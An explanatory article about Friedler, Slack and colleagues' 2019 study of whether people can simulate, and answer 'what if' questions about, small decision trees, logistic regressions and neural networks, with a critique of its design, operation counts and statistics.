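# Sorelle Friedler's User Study on the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models

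## Which models are called interpretable, and why test that on people

In 2019 four computer scientists tested how well people could follow small machine learning models, which are procedures that a computer has fitted to past examples in order to classify new ones. They asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what a model would predict, and then what it would predict if one number in the input changed. They wanted to know whether decision trees and logistic regression, two kinds of model that researchers habitually call interpretable, really are interpretable, and whether counting a model's operations could replace testing it on people. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2019) reports that people did best with decision trees. Of the respondents included in the analysis, 64% got both answers right for decision trees, compared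 with 46% for logistic regression and 36% for neural networks. People also took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only with decision trees.

Sorelle Friedler and Dylan Slack, two of the study's four researchers, were at Haverford College, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania. Friedler is a computer scientist there who studies the fairness and interpretability of machine learning, and she supervised Slack's undergraduate thesis. In *Dylan Slack 19*, a Haverford College profile from the year he graduated, Slack describes their shared interest in how usable models are and "how well people can understand the motivations behind their decisions". Carlos Scheidegger was at the University of Arizona and Chitradeep Dutta Roy at the University of Utah.

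They posted a preprint in February 2019 and revised it in the middle of the year. The third version, Slack, Friedler and colleagues' *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, is a shorter paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The workshop was non-archival, so acceptance did not count as formal publication. In her curriculum vitae, Friedler (2025) still lists the study under workshop papers and technical reports. She names a fuller version, later published by a journal or conference, for many other entries in that list but not for this one.

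### Three ways to reach a yes or no

A lender might use a model that takes two inputs, an applicant's income and debts in thousands of dollars, and returns yes or no to a loan. One applicant has an income of 30 and debts of 20.

A decision tree is a chart of questions. Suppose the first question is whether an applicant's debts exceed 15. If they don't, the answer is yes; otherwise, the next question is whether income exceeds 50. For an applicant with debts above 15 and income below 50, the answer is no, and finding it takes two comparisons and no arithmetic.

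Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If income has a weight of 0.1, debt has a weight of −0.2, and the constant is 0.5, the total is 0.1 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 + 0.5 = −0.5. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), where e is about 2.7, converts this to 0.38. A result of 0.5 or more counts as yes, so the answer is again no.

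A neural network does sums of this kind in layers. "Nodes" between the inputs and the answer each compute their own weighted sum and pass on the result, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose one node computes 0.1 × debt − 0.05 × income, which is 0.5, and another computes 0.1 × income − 0.25 × debt, which is −2, so it passes on zero. The last step multiplies the first node's value by −2 and the second's by 1, then adds 0.5. The total is −0.5, which the conversion turns into 0.38, so the answer is no.

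All three procedures are explicit, and at this size anyone could carry them out with a pencil. Yet people commonly believe that decision trees and logistic regression are interpretable, and that they are more so than neural networks. Friedler and colleagues call these beliefs "folk hypotheses". Companies act on them. For example, Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

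### Two tasks with right answers

Interpretability can mean several things, and Friedler and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow part of it. They separate global interpretability, which is understanding a whole trained model and all its decision paths, from local interpretability, which is understanding what the model does with one particular input and with small changes to it. Understanding the lender's tree globally means knowing every route through it, while understanding it locally for this applicant only requires knowing the route that led to the refusal and how small changes to the application would affect the result.

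They then defined a model as locally interpretable if people can do two things with it. The first, simulatability, is to run the model by hand on a given input and get the right output. The second, "what if" local explainability, is to tell what the model would predict after a small change to an input whose original result they have already worked out.

The lender's three models help show why the second task might be harder for some models than for others. Suppose the applicant's debt falls from 20 to 14. In the tree, the answer to the first question changes, and the new branch leads directly to yes. With logistic regression, there is a shortcut. Multiplying the change in debt, −6, by its weight, −0.2, shows that the total rises by 1.2, from −0.5 to 0.7, so the answer becomes yes. In the network, the same shortcut gives the wrong total. The first node's sum drops from 0.5 to −0.1, so the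 node passes on zero, and the final total rises by 1.0 instead of the 1.2 that simple proportion would give. The answer is yes either way here, but with other numbers the shortcut could give the wrong answer, so the only safe method is to work through the nodes again.

The paper's example of why someone might want to do this by hand is a defence attorney whose client has received a risk assessment score, together with the model that produced it. If the model is simulatable, the attorney and client can see which factors went into the score and check that it was calculated correctly. If it also allows "what if" answers, the attorney can find out whether the client would have received a different score had the client been of another race or sex, and use that to challenge the assessment in court. A change of race is hardly a small change in the sense of the definition, but the attorney would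 still alter one entry and work out the result. Reproducing the original score shows only that the calculation is right, not whether the model's weights are defensible.

### Lipton's doubt about the labels

The term simulatability comes from Zachary Lipton, whose essay attacked authors for calling their models interpretable without defining interpretability or arguing that their models had it. He proposed that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. This requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.

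Lipton concluded that linear models (the family that includes logistic regression), rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, which counts against the folk hypotheses. People can disagree about what counts as a reasonable time to work through a model, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, but human capacity is limited, so any model eventually becomes too large to work through in that time. For example, a logistic regression with ten thousand inputs is easy to describe but impractical to compute by hand. A deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

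As he observed, size can mean the size of the whole model or the amount of computation needed for one prediction. A full decision tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but a person classifying one applicant answers only ten. That person has done every calculation needed for the prediction without contemplating the whole model at once. The study counts this as simulating the model. This definition suits its local question, but it also favours trees, because a logistic regression or a neural network requires all of its arithmetic for every input.

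Lipton treats simulatability as one of three kinds of transparency. Another is decomposability, which requires each input and parameter to have an intuitive meaning, as "income" does, unlike an anonymous column of data. Friedler and colleagues labelled the inputs on their worksheets only with letters, so participants could simulate a model without knowing what it was about. The study therefore separates simulatability from decomposability but does not test decomposability.

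In the magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) added the advice that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition, and the study follows it. Friedler and colleagues also accept his point that a small neural network may well be more interpretable than a very large decision tree. If so, comparing a few particular trees with a few particular networks can't settle which kind of model is easier to follow, since the result may depend on their sizes. To put all kinds of models on a common scale, Friedler and colleagues proposed the runtime operation count, which is the number of arithmetic and boolean (true-or-false) operations a model performs to classify one input. They predicted that people would take longer and make more mistakes as this count increased.

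### When a number may replace a person

Researchers have long used such counts in place of human subjects. They claim that some class of model is interpretable, or that models with fewer parts are, and then try to optimise within that class. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) thought that this practice rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some value in that notion because the researchers who apply it are themselves human. But it doesn't help determine whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable, or how a model that uses few features compares with one that uses few typical examples.

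They sorted evaluation into three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
| Human-grounded | People, who may be laypeople | A simplified task | A person predicts a model's output from an explanation and an input |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A proxy task | A researcher shows that a new model has fewer parts than its rivals |

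Evaluations further down the table cost less but give less direct evidence. Doctors' time is expensive, but an experiment with them tests exactly what the system is for. Laypeople are cheaper and more numerous, and simple tasks let the experimenter control things like overall complexity. A proxy, which is a quantity computed without human subjects, costs almost nothing. But Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that proxies are most appropriate once someone has validated the class of model or the measure on people. A researcher who reports a more accurate decision tree as progress in interpretability is assuming that experiments have already shown that people can interpret decision trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow exceptions when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

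Friedler and colleagues worked at the second level, testing members of the public on synthetic data. Their two tasks closely resemble two that Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested. The simulatability task is nearly identical to forward simulation. The "what if" task is the reverse of counterfactual simulation, which in its basic form shows a person an output and has them say what would have to change in the input to produce a different one, as a rejected loan applicant might want to know. In the "what if" task, the person answers the attorney's question of what a given change would have done, which is easier to grade because it has a single right answer.

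The operation count was an attempt to justify evaluating models at the third level. If the count reliably tracks how well people do, a researcher could compute it for a new model and skip the experiment. That would connect the bottom two rows of the table. The connection to the top row would still depend on whether people who can run a model on a worksheet are any better at defending a client or spotting a faulty score, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as a separate problem.

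### How rarely anyone asks people

Experiments on people have remained uncommon. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning" in titles and abstracts. They found 18,254 papers, of which 253 also mentioned human testing. Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested the proposed method on human subjects.

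The figure is probably too low. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so a paper counted as untested if its title and abstract lacked certain phrases. The filter looked for "human" or "user" closely followed by a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study". The abstract of Friedler and colleagues' paper describes "a user study with 1000 participants" and contains none of the phrases the filter accepted. The search also left out workshop papers, review articles and anything not in English. The broad set includes work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, where a test on lay users may not be relevant.

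Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the search needs refining, but say that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. Surveys based on reading every paper in a smaller sample have found higher shares. One that they cite, by Meike Nauta and colleagues, found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated their method with users. Another survey found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. For prominent papers that propose a method, one in five seems a better guess than one in a hundred, though that still means most of them offer no evidence from people.

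Existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable or preferred it to a plainly worse alternative. These questions measure participants' impressions, but someone can find a model clear and still be wrong about what it will predict.

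## How the test was built and run

Friedler and colleagues asked participants yes-or-no questions whose answers could be checked against the model's output, rather than asking whether a model seemed clear. Scores on these questions also depend on how large each model is, how it is displayed, which inputs participants receive and what they already know. Much of the design was meant to hold these factors constant while the type of model changed.

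### Small models, two formats

The researchers trained every model with scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning. They used decision trees and logistic regression to test the folk hypotheses, and neural networks for comparison.

The trees had no depth limit, so each kept adding questions until it had separated the training examples, and it could grow deep even with only two inputs. In one two-input tree shown in the paper, one example reaches its answer after five questions and another after ten. The researchers needed this wide range of path lengths to test whether longer work leads to more mistakes. The neural networks had to be tiny, with layers of three nodes, so that people could work through them by hand. The neural network results therefore come from models far smaller than those in practical use.

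Participants saw each tree as an ordinary flow chart. Logistic regression has no equally familiar picture, and the researchers didn't want to assume any mathematics beyond arithmetic, so they made a fill-in-the-blank worksheet. It gave the weights and instructions to multiply across, add down, add a constant and put the total into a formula. For the network, they repeated this worksheet for every node, with one page per layer.

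The formats differ in how much writing they require. A two-input logistic regression has four blanks: two products, a total and an updated total. The published two-input network has 38 blanks, and a tree has none. A lower score on the network could therefore come from copying and multiplication errors as well as any difficulty understanding it. Friedler and colleagues chose to use one format per model and left the effect of varying the format to future studies.

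For the "what if" task, participants got back their worksheets with their earlier answers filled in, including any arithmetic mistakes, and no new blanks. New blanks would have let them rerun the simulation, and the researchers wanted to know whether people could work out the effect of a change without doing so. The trees came back as the same flow chart, so participants could follow the new route from the top. The "what if" task was therefore a second simulation for trees, while the other two models required participants to reason about the change or recalculate without blanks to fill in.

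### One worksheet worked through

The paper prints a completed network worksheet with two inputs, a = −85 and b = −17. Nodes f, g and h take the inputs, nodes j, k and l take the results of f, g and h, and the last step combines the results of j, k and l. As in the lender's network, a node passes on zero if its total is negative. The last column gives the totals for the "what if" question, in which a changes to −89 and b stays the same.

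| Step | Calculation | Total, a = −85 | Passed on | Total, a = −89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | −2.42a + 0b + 0.84 | 206.54 | 206.54 | 216.22 |
| g | −0.21a + 0.05b − 0.58 | 16.42 | 16.42 | 17.26 |
| h | 1.32a + 0.06b + 0.31 | −112.91 | 0 | −118.19 |
| j | 0f + 0g + 0h − 0.83 | −0.83 | 0 | −0.83 |
| k | −1.02f − 0.89g + 0.81h + 4.09 | −221.19 | 0 | −231.82 |
| l | −0.39f − 0.23g + 0.31h − 0.73 | −85.06 | 0 | −89.03 |
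| Answer | 0j + 2k + 0.57l − 4.78 | −4.78 | No | −4.78 |

The worksheet then has the participant calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−t)), where t is the final total and 2.7 stands in for e. It suggests typing the formula into Google's search bar. For t = −4.78 the result is about 0.009, which is below 0.5, so the answer is "No".

Participants didn't need this step, though it looks like the hardest, because the sign of the total, t, determines the answer. The fraction exceeds 0.5 exactly when 2.7^(−t) is less than 1, that is, when t is positive. A total of zero gives 0.5, which the worksheet counts as "Yes". Rounding e to 2.7 therefore can't change the answer. The logistic regression worksheet ends with the same formula. Participants who saw the shortcut saved time. The others could get a correct total and still lose the point by mistyping the formula.

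The "what if" question also has a short solution. Lowering a from −85 to −89 raises f and g, because a has a negative weight in both, and pushes h further below zero, so h still outputs zero. The weights on f and g are negative in k and l, so both totals fall further below zero and both nodes still output zero. The output of node j doesn't depend on its inputs. The inputs to the last step are therefore unchanged, so the total is still −4.78 and the answer is still "No". A participant could see this from the signs without multiplying anything, but would have to understand how one layer feeds the next.

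An even shorter route to the network's answer is to check whether a is negative. With the printed weights and whole-number inputs, the network answers "Yes" when a is zero or more and "No" when a is negative, as long as b is between −300 and 300. This one check gives the same answer as working through all 38 blanks. The worksheet doesn't show this rule, so someone could complete it perfectly without learning what the network does. In this small example, a person can have local interpretability without global interpretability.

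### Made-up data and balanced inputs

The researchers generated their own data so that no participant could draw on knowledge of the subject. If the inputs had been income and debt, people might have guessed that heavy debt leads to a loan refusal and been right without using the model. The inputs were instead called a and b, so participants had only the model to rely on. As Friedler and colleagues acknowledge, the test therefore can't show how knowledge of a field helps or misleads people who read a model about it.

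Three of the four datasets had what the paper calls rotation around an axis, and one of the two-input datasets did not. Rotation matters for trees in particular because a tree compares one input at a time with a threshold. It can separate two groups with one comparison if the boundary between them is vertical or horizontal, but it can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of many comparisons. Logistic regression uses the same amount of arithmetic for either kind of boundary. The network in the worked example probably belongs to the dataset without rotation, since b hardly affects its output.

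All the datasets were simple enough for every kind of model to classify almost perfectly. The researchers trained the models on 80% of each dataset and used the other 20% for testing and as the source of inputs to show people. To change an input, they picked one of its values at random, drew a replacement from a bell curve centred on the old value, and rounded it. They set the curve's standard deviation to 10, a tenth of the data's standard deviation, so that the change would be noticeable but not extreme.

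From these pairs of original and changed inputs, they chose eight for each trained model. The answer was yes for half of the original inputs and half of the changed inputs, and it changed in half of the pairs. These conditions require two pairs that stay at yes, two that stay at no, two that go from yes to no and two that go from no to yes. Someone who tossed a coin would get each task right 50% of the time and get both right 25% of the time. Someone who solved the first task and repeated that answer for the second would also score only 50% on the second.

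Because half of the changes altered the model's answer, the scores are easy to compare with guessing, but the inputs are not typical. Small changes seldom alter a model's answer. If the data followed a single bell curve and the answer depended on whether the altered value was above average, changes of this size would flip about 3% of answers. To reach 50%, the researchers must have picked many inputs close to the boundary where the answer changes. In everyday use, guessing that the answer stays the same would be right much more often than it was here.

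### A thousand people at $3.50 each

The researchers first watched a student attempt all three kinds of model. They then ran two pilots with about 40 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. Most people seemed to need 20 to 30 minutes, but some took far longer. The researchers dropped a planned ten-input dataset, added the dataset without rotation, and set a time limit of 80 minutes. They also found during the pilots that the survey software was not recording how long people spent on the "what if" question.

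For the full study, the researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, excluding anyone who had taken part in the pilots. All had at least a high school education and a rating above 75 out of 100 on the site. Each person received $3.50. Prolific calculated the average pay at $6.37 an hour, which implies about 33 minutes per person, and it expects researchers to pay at least $6.50 an hour. The university's ethics board exempted the study from full review because the survey was impersonal and the data anonymous.

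Each participant worked through one decision tree, one logistic regression and one neural network, in random order. No one saw the same dataset twice, so that participants could not use what they remembered from one model on the next. One person's three scores are therefore hard to compare, because the models differed in data as well as in kind, but random allocation evens this out over hundreds of people. Each kind of model had 32 input pairs, so only about 30 people answered each pair.

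Paid participants can click through a survey without trying, and guesses on a yes-or-no question are right half the time. So Friedler and colleagues opened with a personal greeting from "Dylan, a student" and included a basic addition question. At the end, they asked people whether they had answered to the best of their ability, and promised to pay them regardless of their answer. The analysis excluded 18 people who failed the addition question and another 52 who passed it but said they had not done their best, leaving 930 "confident respondents".

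Emails from participants suggest that the final question did not work quite as intended. Many who answered no had apparently worked hard but doubted their results. Removing them may have raised the scores, since people who doubt their answers probably make more mistakes. They were only about 5% of the sample, so the effect can't be large.

The researchers also preregistered their hypotheses, filing them publicly so that nobody could adjust the predictions to fit the data. The main hypotheses were their two predictions about the operation count, with completion time judged only on people who got the right answer. The exploratory questions were whether arithmetic and boolean operations have different effects and how the count relates to the "what if" task. The preregistered hypotheses did not include the comparison of trees, logistic regression and networks, which produced the study's best-known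 result.

### Counting the operations

The runtime operation count is the number of arithmetic and boolean operations a model performs on one input, counting memory lookups as arithmetic. For trees, the count depends on the path the input takes, but for the other two models it is the same for every input.

Scikit-learn runs much of its code in faster languages such as C and Fortran, where a Python tool can't observe individual operations. The researchers therefore rewrote the prediction step of all three models in plain Python. Python translates a program into bytecode, a list of elementary instructions, and then runs them one by one. It can also call a monitoring function as the program runs, but by default only once per line, and a line may contain several operations.

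To get around this, they used a trick that the programmer Ned Batchelder described in *Wicked hack* (2008). They edited the compiled files so that every instruction appeared to have its own line number. Python then called the monitoring function at every instruction, and the function added the instruction to the tally if it was an arithmetic or boolean operation. Anyone repeating the count can do without the trick, because Python 3.7 added a built-in option for monitoring each instruction (*bpo-31344*).

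In a tree, the program performs three operations at each question: it looks up a value (arithmetic), checks whether it has reached an end point (boolean) and makes the comparison that decides which way to go (boolean). At the end point, it does one more lookup and one more check. An input that passes through d questions therefore needs 3d + 2 operations, of which d + 1 are arithmetic and 2d + 1 are boolean. This matches the paper's two examples. The input that passes through five questions takes 6 + 11 = 17 operations, and the one that passes through ten takes 11 + 21 = 32.

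The formula also shows that the operation count only loosely matches a person's effort. Someone reading the flow chart makes five or ten comparisons. The lookups and end-point checks, about two-thirds of the total, take almost no effort, yet each counts as much as multiplying −85 by −2.42. By hand, a two-input logistic regression takes two multiplications and two additions before the final formula, far fewer than 32 operations, but most people would want a calculator for it.

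For the "what if" task, the researchers counted the decision tree's operations on the changed input. For the other models, they reused the operation count from the first task. That count covers a full recalculation, although the worksheet had no blanks for one.

Later work on a similar measure supports the decision to rewrite the models. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared policies, the rules by which a reinforcement learning system chooses its actions. They used the time a computer needs to choose one action and the policy's size in bytes as stand-ins for simulatability, with no human subjects. They first "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that runs one step at a time. For example, a linear policy written as a single command became three written-out weighted sums and the comparisons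 that pick the largest.

When Kohler and colleagues skipped the unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same score even if one had many more parameters than another. The measurements mostly reflected how the software packaged the models. Unlike a timing, an operation count doesn't depend on the speed of the machine, but it leaves out how much there is to read in the whole model, which a separate measure of size captures.

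### Two set-up errors

Friedler and colleagues ran the full study twice, and the published results come from the 1,000 people in the second run. The researchers had entered much of the survey by hand, and in the first run the "what if" pages showed some participants' earlier work incorrectly. The pilots had not caught the error. It damaged the task because participants relied mainly on that earlier work when answering questions about logistic regression and neural networks. The researchers discarded the first run and repeated the whole study. They report that the first results matched the later ones wherever the incomplete data allowed a conclusion.

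The second run had a fault too. For one of the two-input datasets with a tree, the survey closed early for anyone who received either of two particular inputs. Prolific replaced them with people who got different inputs and datasets, so the study kept its 1,000 participants but has 30 input pairs for trees instead of 32. Inputs were assigned at random, so the loss didn't favour stronger or weaker participants. It may have slightly upset the balance between pairs in which the answer changed and pairs in which it stayed the same. If the answer changed in both missing pairs, a person who always repeated a correct first answer would score 53% on the trees' "what if" task instead of 50%.

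### Where the versions disagree

The first version of the paper describes datasets with two, four and eight inputs, and says that the researchers cut the largest from ten to eight after the pilots. The revised version lists two, three and five. Both describe a single study of 1,000 people, so one list must be wrong. The published logistic regression worksheet has five inputs, a to e, which fits only the revised version. The models scored at least 99% on the test data in one version and 100% in the other.

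A larger discrepancy concerns the number of hidden layers in the network, meaning layers between the inputs and the output. The text describes one, with three nodes, but the printed worksheet shows two (f, g and h, followed by j, k and l). Perhaps the researchers counted f, g and h as the input layer. A two-input network with one hidden layer of three nodes needs nine multiplications, while the one on the worksheet needs 18. Participants worked from the worksheet, so it is the better guide to what they faced. Anyone repeating the study should check both points against the survey files, for which the papers give a public GitHub address.

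## What participants got right, and how to read the numbers

People did best with decision trees on both tasks. The table counts correct answers among the 930 confident respondents. The last column gives the average score someone would get by tossing a coin for each answer.

| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Coin tossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) | 50% |
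| "What if" | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) | 50% |
| Both tasks | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) | 25% |

### The tests and the verdicts

To judge each kind of model on its own, Friedler and colleagues compared its scores with 50% using an exact binomial test. This gives a p-value, the probability that 930 people who were all guessing would end up at least this far from half right. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Five of the six scores had p-values below one in a million. The exception was the network's "what if" score, at 0.78. (The printed p-value for simulating networks, 7.34 × 5.5⁻⁸, contains a typing error. The counts give 7.3 × 10⁻⁸.)

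Friedler and her coauthors concluded that people could simulate decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks, but could answer "what if" questions only about the first two. Local interpretability requires both abilities, so neural networks did not qualify.

The study compared the models using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if two models were in fact equally easy. The tests were one-sided, so they counted only gaps in the expected direction, with trees ahead of both other models and logistic regression ahead of networks. Eight of the nine comparisons were significant. The exception was logistic regression against networks on simulation, which had a p-value of 1.3. On both tasks together, the odds of success were 3.1 times as high with a tree as with a network.

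That figure is above 1, which is impossible for a probability, because the researchers multiplied every p-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered. They published 15 of those tests. Without an adjustment, 28 tests at the 0.05 level would produce one or two false positives on average if there were no real effects. Multiplying the p-values, known as a Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less.

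### Better than guessing

In these findings, "interpretable" means that people did better than chance. Fewer than half of them got both logistic regression answers right, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. An attorney with a 64% chance of correctly recalculating a client's risk score could hardly rely on the result in court.

The verdict also depends on how many people took part. With 930 respondents, a model needs about 55% correct answers to pass the corrected test. With twice as many respondents and the same accuracy, the network's 54% on "what if" questions would just have passed, and the network would have counted as locally interpretable.

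Correcting for guessing gives a better idea of how many people could do the tasks. Suppose a share k of people can work out the answer, and everyone else guesses and is right half the time. The share of correct answers is then p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1. For simulation, this gives about 54% for trees, 27% for logistic regression and 20% for networks. For the "what if" task, it gives 55%, 25% and 7%. The order of the models stays the same, but the differences look larger. On simulation, trees lead networks by 77% to 60% before the correction and by 54% to 20% after it.

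Examiners have used this correction for true-false questions since 1920, usually in the form "right minus wrong". Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, list the standard objections to it. It assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly, though many have partial knowledge, and it treats every wrong answer as a failed guess, though some are slips. On the worksheets, someone who understood every step could still drop a minus sign, so the correction may understate how many people could follow the model. Informed guessing would make it overstate that number.

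The assumption fails for networks. If it held, people who got the simulation wrong would have been guessing, and at least 50% of them should have answered the "what if" question correctly. Only 162 of the 374 (43%) did. Their earlier mistakes probably carried over, since the survey showed them their own worksheets again.

The 27% score for logistic regression is still strikingly low, given that the worksheet asked for a few multiplications and a sum, and participants could use a calculator. Many people may have had trouble with the final formula, or guessed to save time, since they received $3.50 whatever they answered. The score therefore reflects effort and care as well as how easy the model is to follow.

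### Two results that depend on the correction

Dividing the two non-significant p-values by 28 gives their uncorrected values. The network's "what if" result falls from 0.78 to about 0.028, and the comparison of logistic regression with networks on simulation falls from 1.3 to about 0.046. Each would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold as a single test. The 0.046 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The folk hypotheses do predict a direction, but the researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

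Some correction is reasonable after 28 tests, but Bonferroni's is the strictest in common use. Carter (2026), in *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling*, a guide to comparing groups on many measures, notes that statisticians widely regard it as overly conservative when the tests are correlated. They are correlated here, because each model's scores enter several comparisons. Carter describes two alternatives, and they disagree about this study if one applies them to the 15 published tests:

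- Holm's method relaxes the threshold step by step, starting from the smallest p-value. The network's 0.028 would have to be below 0.025, so it narrowly fails, and the 0.046 fails with it.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, instead of the chance of having any. Both results pass.

The published counts give another reason to doubt that people fail the "what if" task with networks. The task assumes that the person has already worked out the original result. Of the 556 people who had simulated the network correctly, 337 (61%) also got the "what if" question right. If they had all been guessing, a result that far from half would occur less than once in a million times. The overall figure of 54% is lower because it includes people who started from a wrong answer.

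The researchers did not plan this split, and it could make the network look easier to reason about than it is. When an input is far from the boundary between yes and no, an arithmetic slip is less likely to make the simulation wrong, and a small change to the input is less likely to alter the answer. People who simulated such inputs correctly and simply repeated their answer after the change would score above 50%. Even so, the evidence fits a network that is hard to reason about at least as well as one that people can't reason about at all.

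### The same people and the same inputs

Fisher's test assumes that the two groups it compares are independent, but the same 930 people worked on all three kinds of model. For such data, *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, recommends McNemar's test, which counts only the people who succeeded in one condition and failed in the other. The published tables don't include counts of these people, though the study's public data should.

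The mistake probably made the comparisons too cautious. Someone who is careful with arithmetic will tend to do well on every model, so comparing each person's results across models removes some of the variation between people. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, point out that a test for independent groups loses this advantage. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* warns that dependence can also produce too many false positives. That would be a risk here if people who did well on one model tended to do badly on another, which seems unlikely.

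Ignoring the pairing made little difference in any case. Participants guessed so often that one person's answers on two models can be only weakly correlated. If it is roughly right to assume that participants either knew an answer or guessed, allowing for the pairing would lower the p-value for logistic regression against neural networks from 0.046 to about 0.03, which is still far from significant when multiplied by 28.

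Answers about the same pair of original and changed inputs are also dependent, which has the opposite effect and may matter more. About 29 people answered questions about each pair, and some pairs were surely harder than others. Naqvi and colleagues describe the same problem in education trials, where pupils in one classroom resemble each other. They correct for it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r measures how alike its members are. With m = 29 and an r of 0.05, the divisor is 2.4, so 930 answers carry about as much information as 390 independent ones.

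The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, but it shows which findings are fragile. Trees would keep their lead in every comparison, with corrected p-values below 0.001. The corrected p-value for logistic regression's lead over networks on both tasks would rise from 0.0006 to about 0.1. That lead may hold for the inputs in the survey, but the evidence that it extends to other inputs of the same kind is much weaker than it appears from the published figure.

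### The 70 people left out

The study excluded the 70 people who failed the addition question or said they had not done their best. This may have raised the scores slightly, but it can't have changed the models' ranking on both tasks together. On that measure, trees lead logistic regression by 169 people and logistic regression leads networks by 88, so both leads would remain even if all 70 had succeeded only with the weaker model. On simulation alone, logistic regression leads networks by only 36, so the excluded people could in principle have reversed that order. If they had all guessed, the success rates for simulating trees, logistic regression and networks would be 75%, 63% and 59%, within two points of the published rates.

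### Does the operation count predict how people do?

Friedler and colleagues preregistered two predictions, that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the operation count rose, but did not test either one statistically. The evidence for both is a set of scatter plots. The 15 published tests, six comparisons with guessing and nine between models, all concern the folk hypotheses.

The plots support the prediction that people would take longer as the number of operations rose, most clearly on the simulation task. The researchers say this is not very surprising, because the worksheets have people carry out the operations one by one. They were more surprised that time on the "what if" task rose too, but that pattern was clearest for trees, where the "what if" task was a second simulation.

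The researchers analyzed time only for participants who answered correctly, but with yes-or-no questions, this still includes many people who guessed. By the guessing correction, about two-thirds of the correct answers on network simulations were lucky guesses.

Only decision trees showed a clear drop in accuracy as the operation count rose. The researchers saw no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks. They suggested that the range of counts may have been too narrow, or that accuracy may depend less on the count in these models than in trees.

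The design made a trend hard to find. For logistic regression and networks, the operation count changes only with the number of inputs in the dataset, and two of the four datasets had two inputs each. That leaves three different counts for each kind of model. Each point on the plots averages about 30 people, so chance could move a network's point by 18 percentage points in either direction. The counts for logistic regression and networks also don't overlap, so if people do worse on networks, this study can't show whether the cause is the larger number of operations or something else about networks.

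Trees provide better evidence because the operation count varies between inputs within the same model. But long paths occur only in deep trees, which make large charts, so people may have lost their place in a crowded diagram rather than tired of the questions. Comparing short and long paths within a single tree would help settle this.

The abstract reports the fall in accuracy without limiting it to trees, and others have repeated it that way. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) says the study found that interpretability decreases as the number of operations increases. It also describes the count as the operations needed in a user's mind, but the researchers counted the operations in a computer program.

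### Which operations matter

The researchers also plotted the arithmetic operations alone and found the same overall trends. For trees, this result was inevitable because both counts rise with every question on the path, so trees can't show whether one kind of operation is harder for people than another.

Evidence on that question comes from Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They gave 334 people multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas, such as which option is closest to the output for given inputs. They combined correctness and confidence into a score out of 100, and then fitted an equation that predicts the score from a formula's features:

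score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations in a formula. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and a nesting is one of these applied directly to another. Adding a constant to a formula introduces one operation and one number, which lowers the predicted score by 0.9. Taking the sine of an expression lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the expression is itself a square root. By this estimate, a nested sine lowers the score nearly ten times as much as an addition, although a plain count of operations would include each as one.

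The equation explains only about half of the variation in scores and is based on 73 data points, each an average over similar formulas. The respondents came largely from universities and a mathematics forum. The exact weights are therefore uncertain. None of the models in Friedler and colleagues' study contains a nested sine, but their operation count has the same weakness on a smaller scale because it gives lookups and multiplications equal weight.

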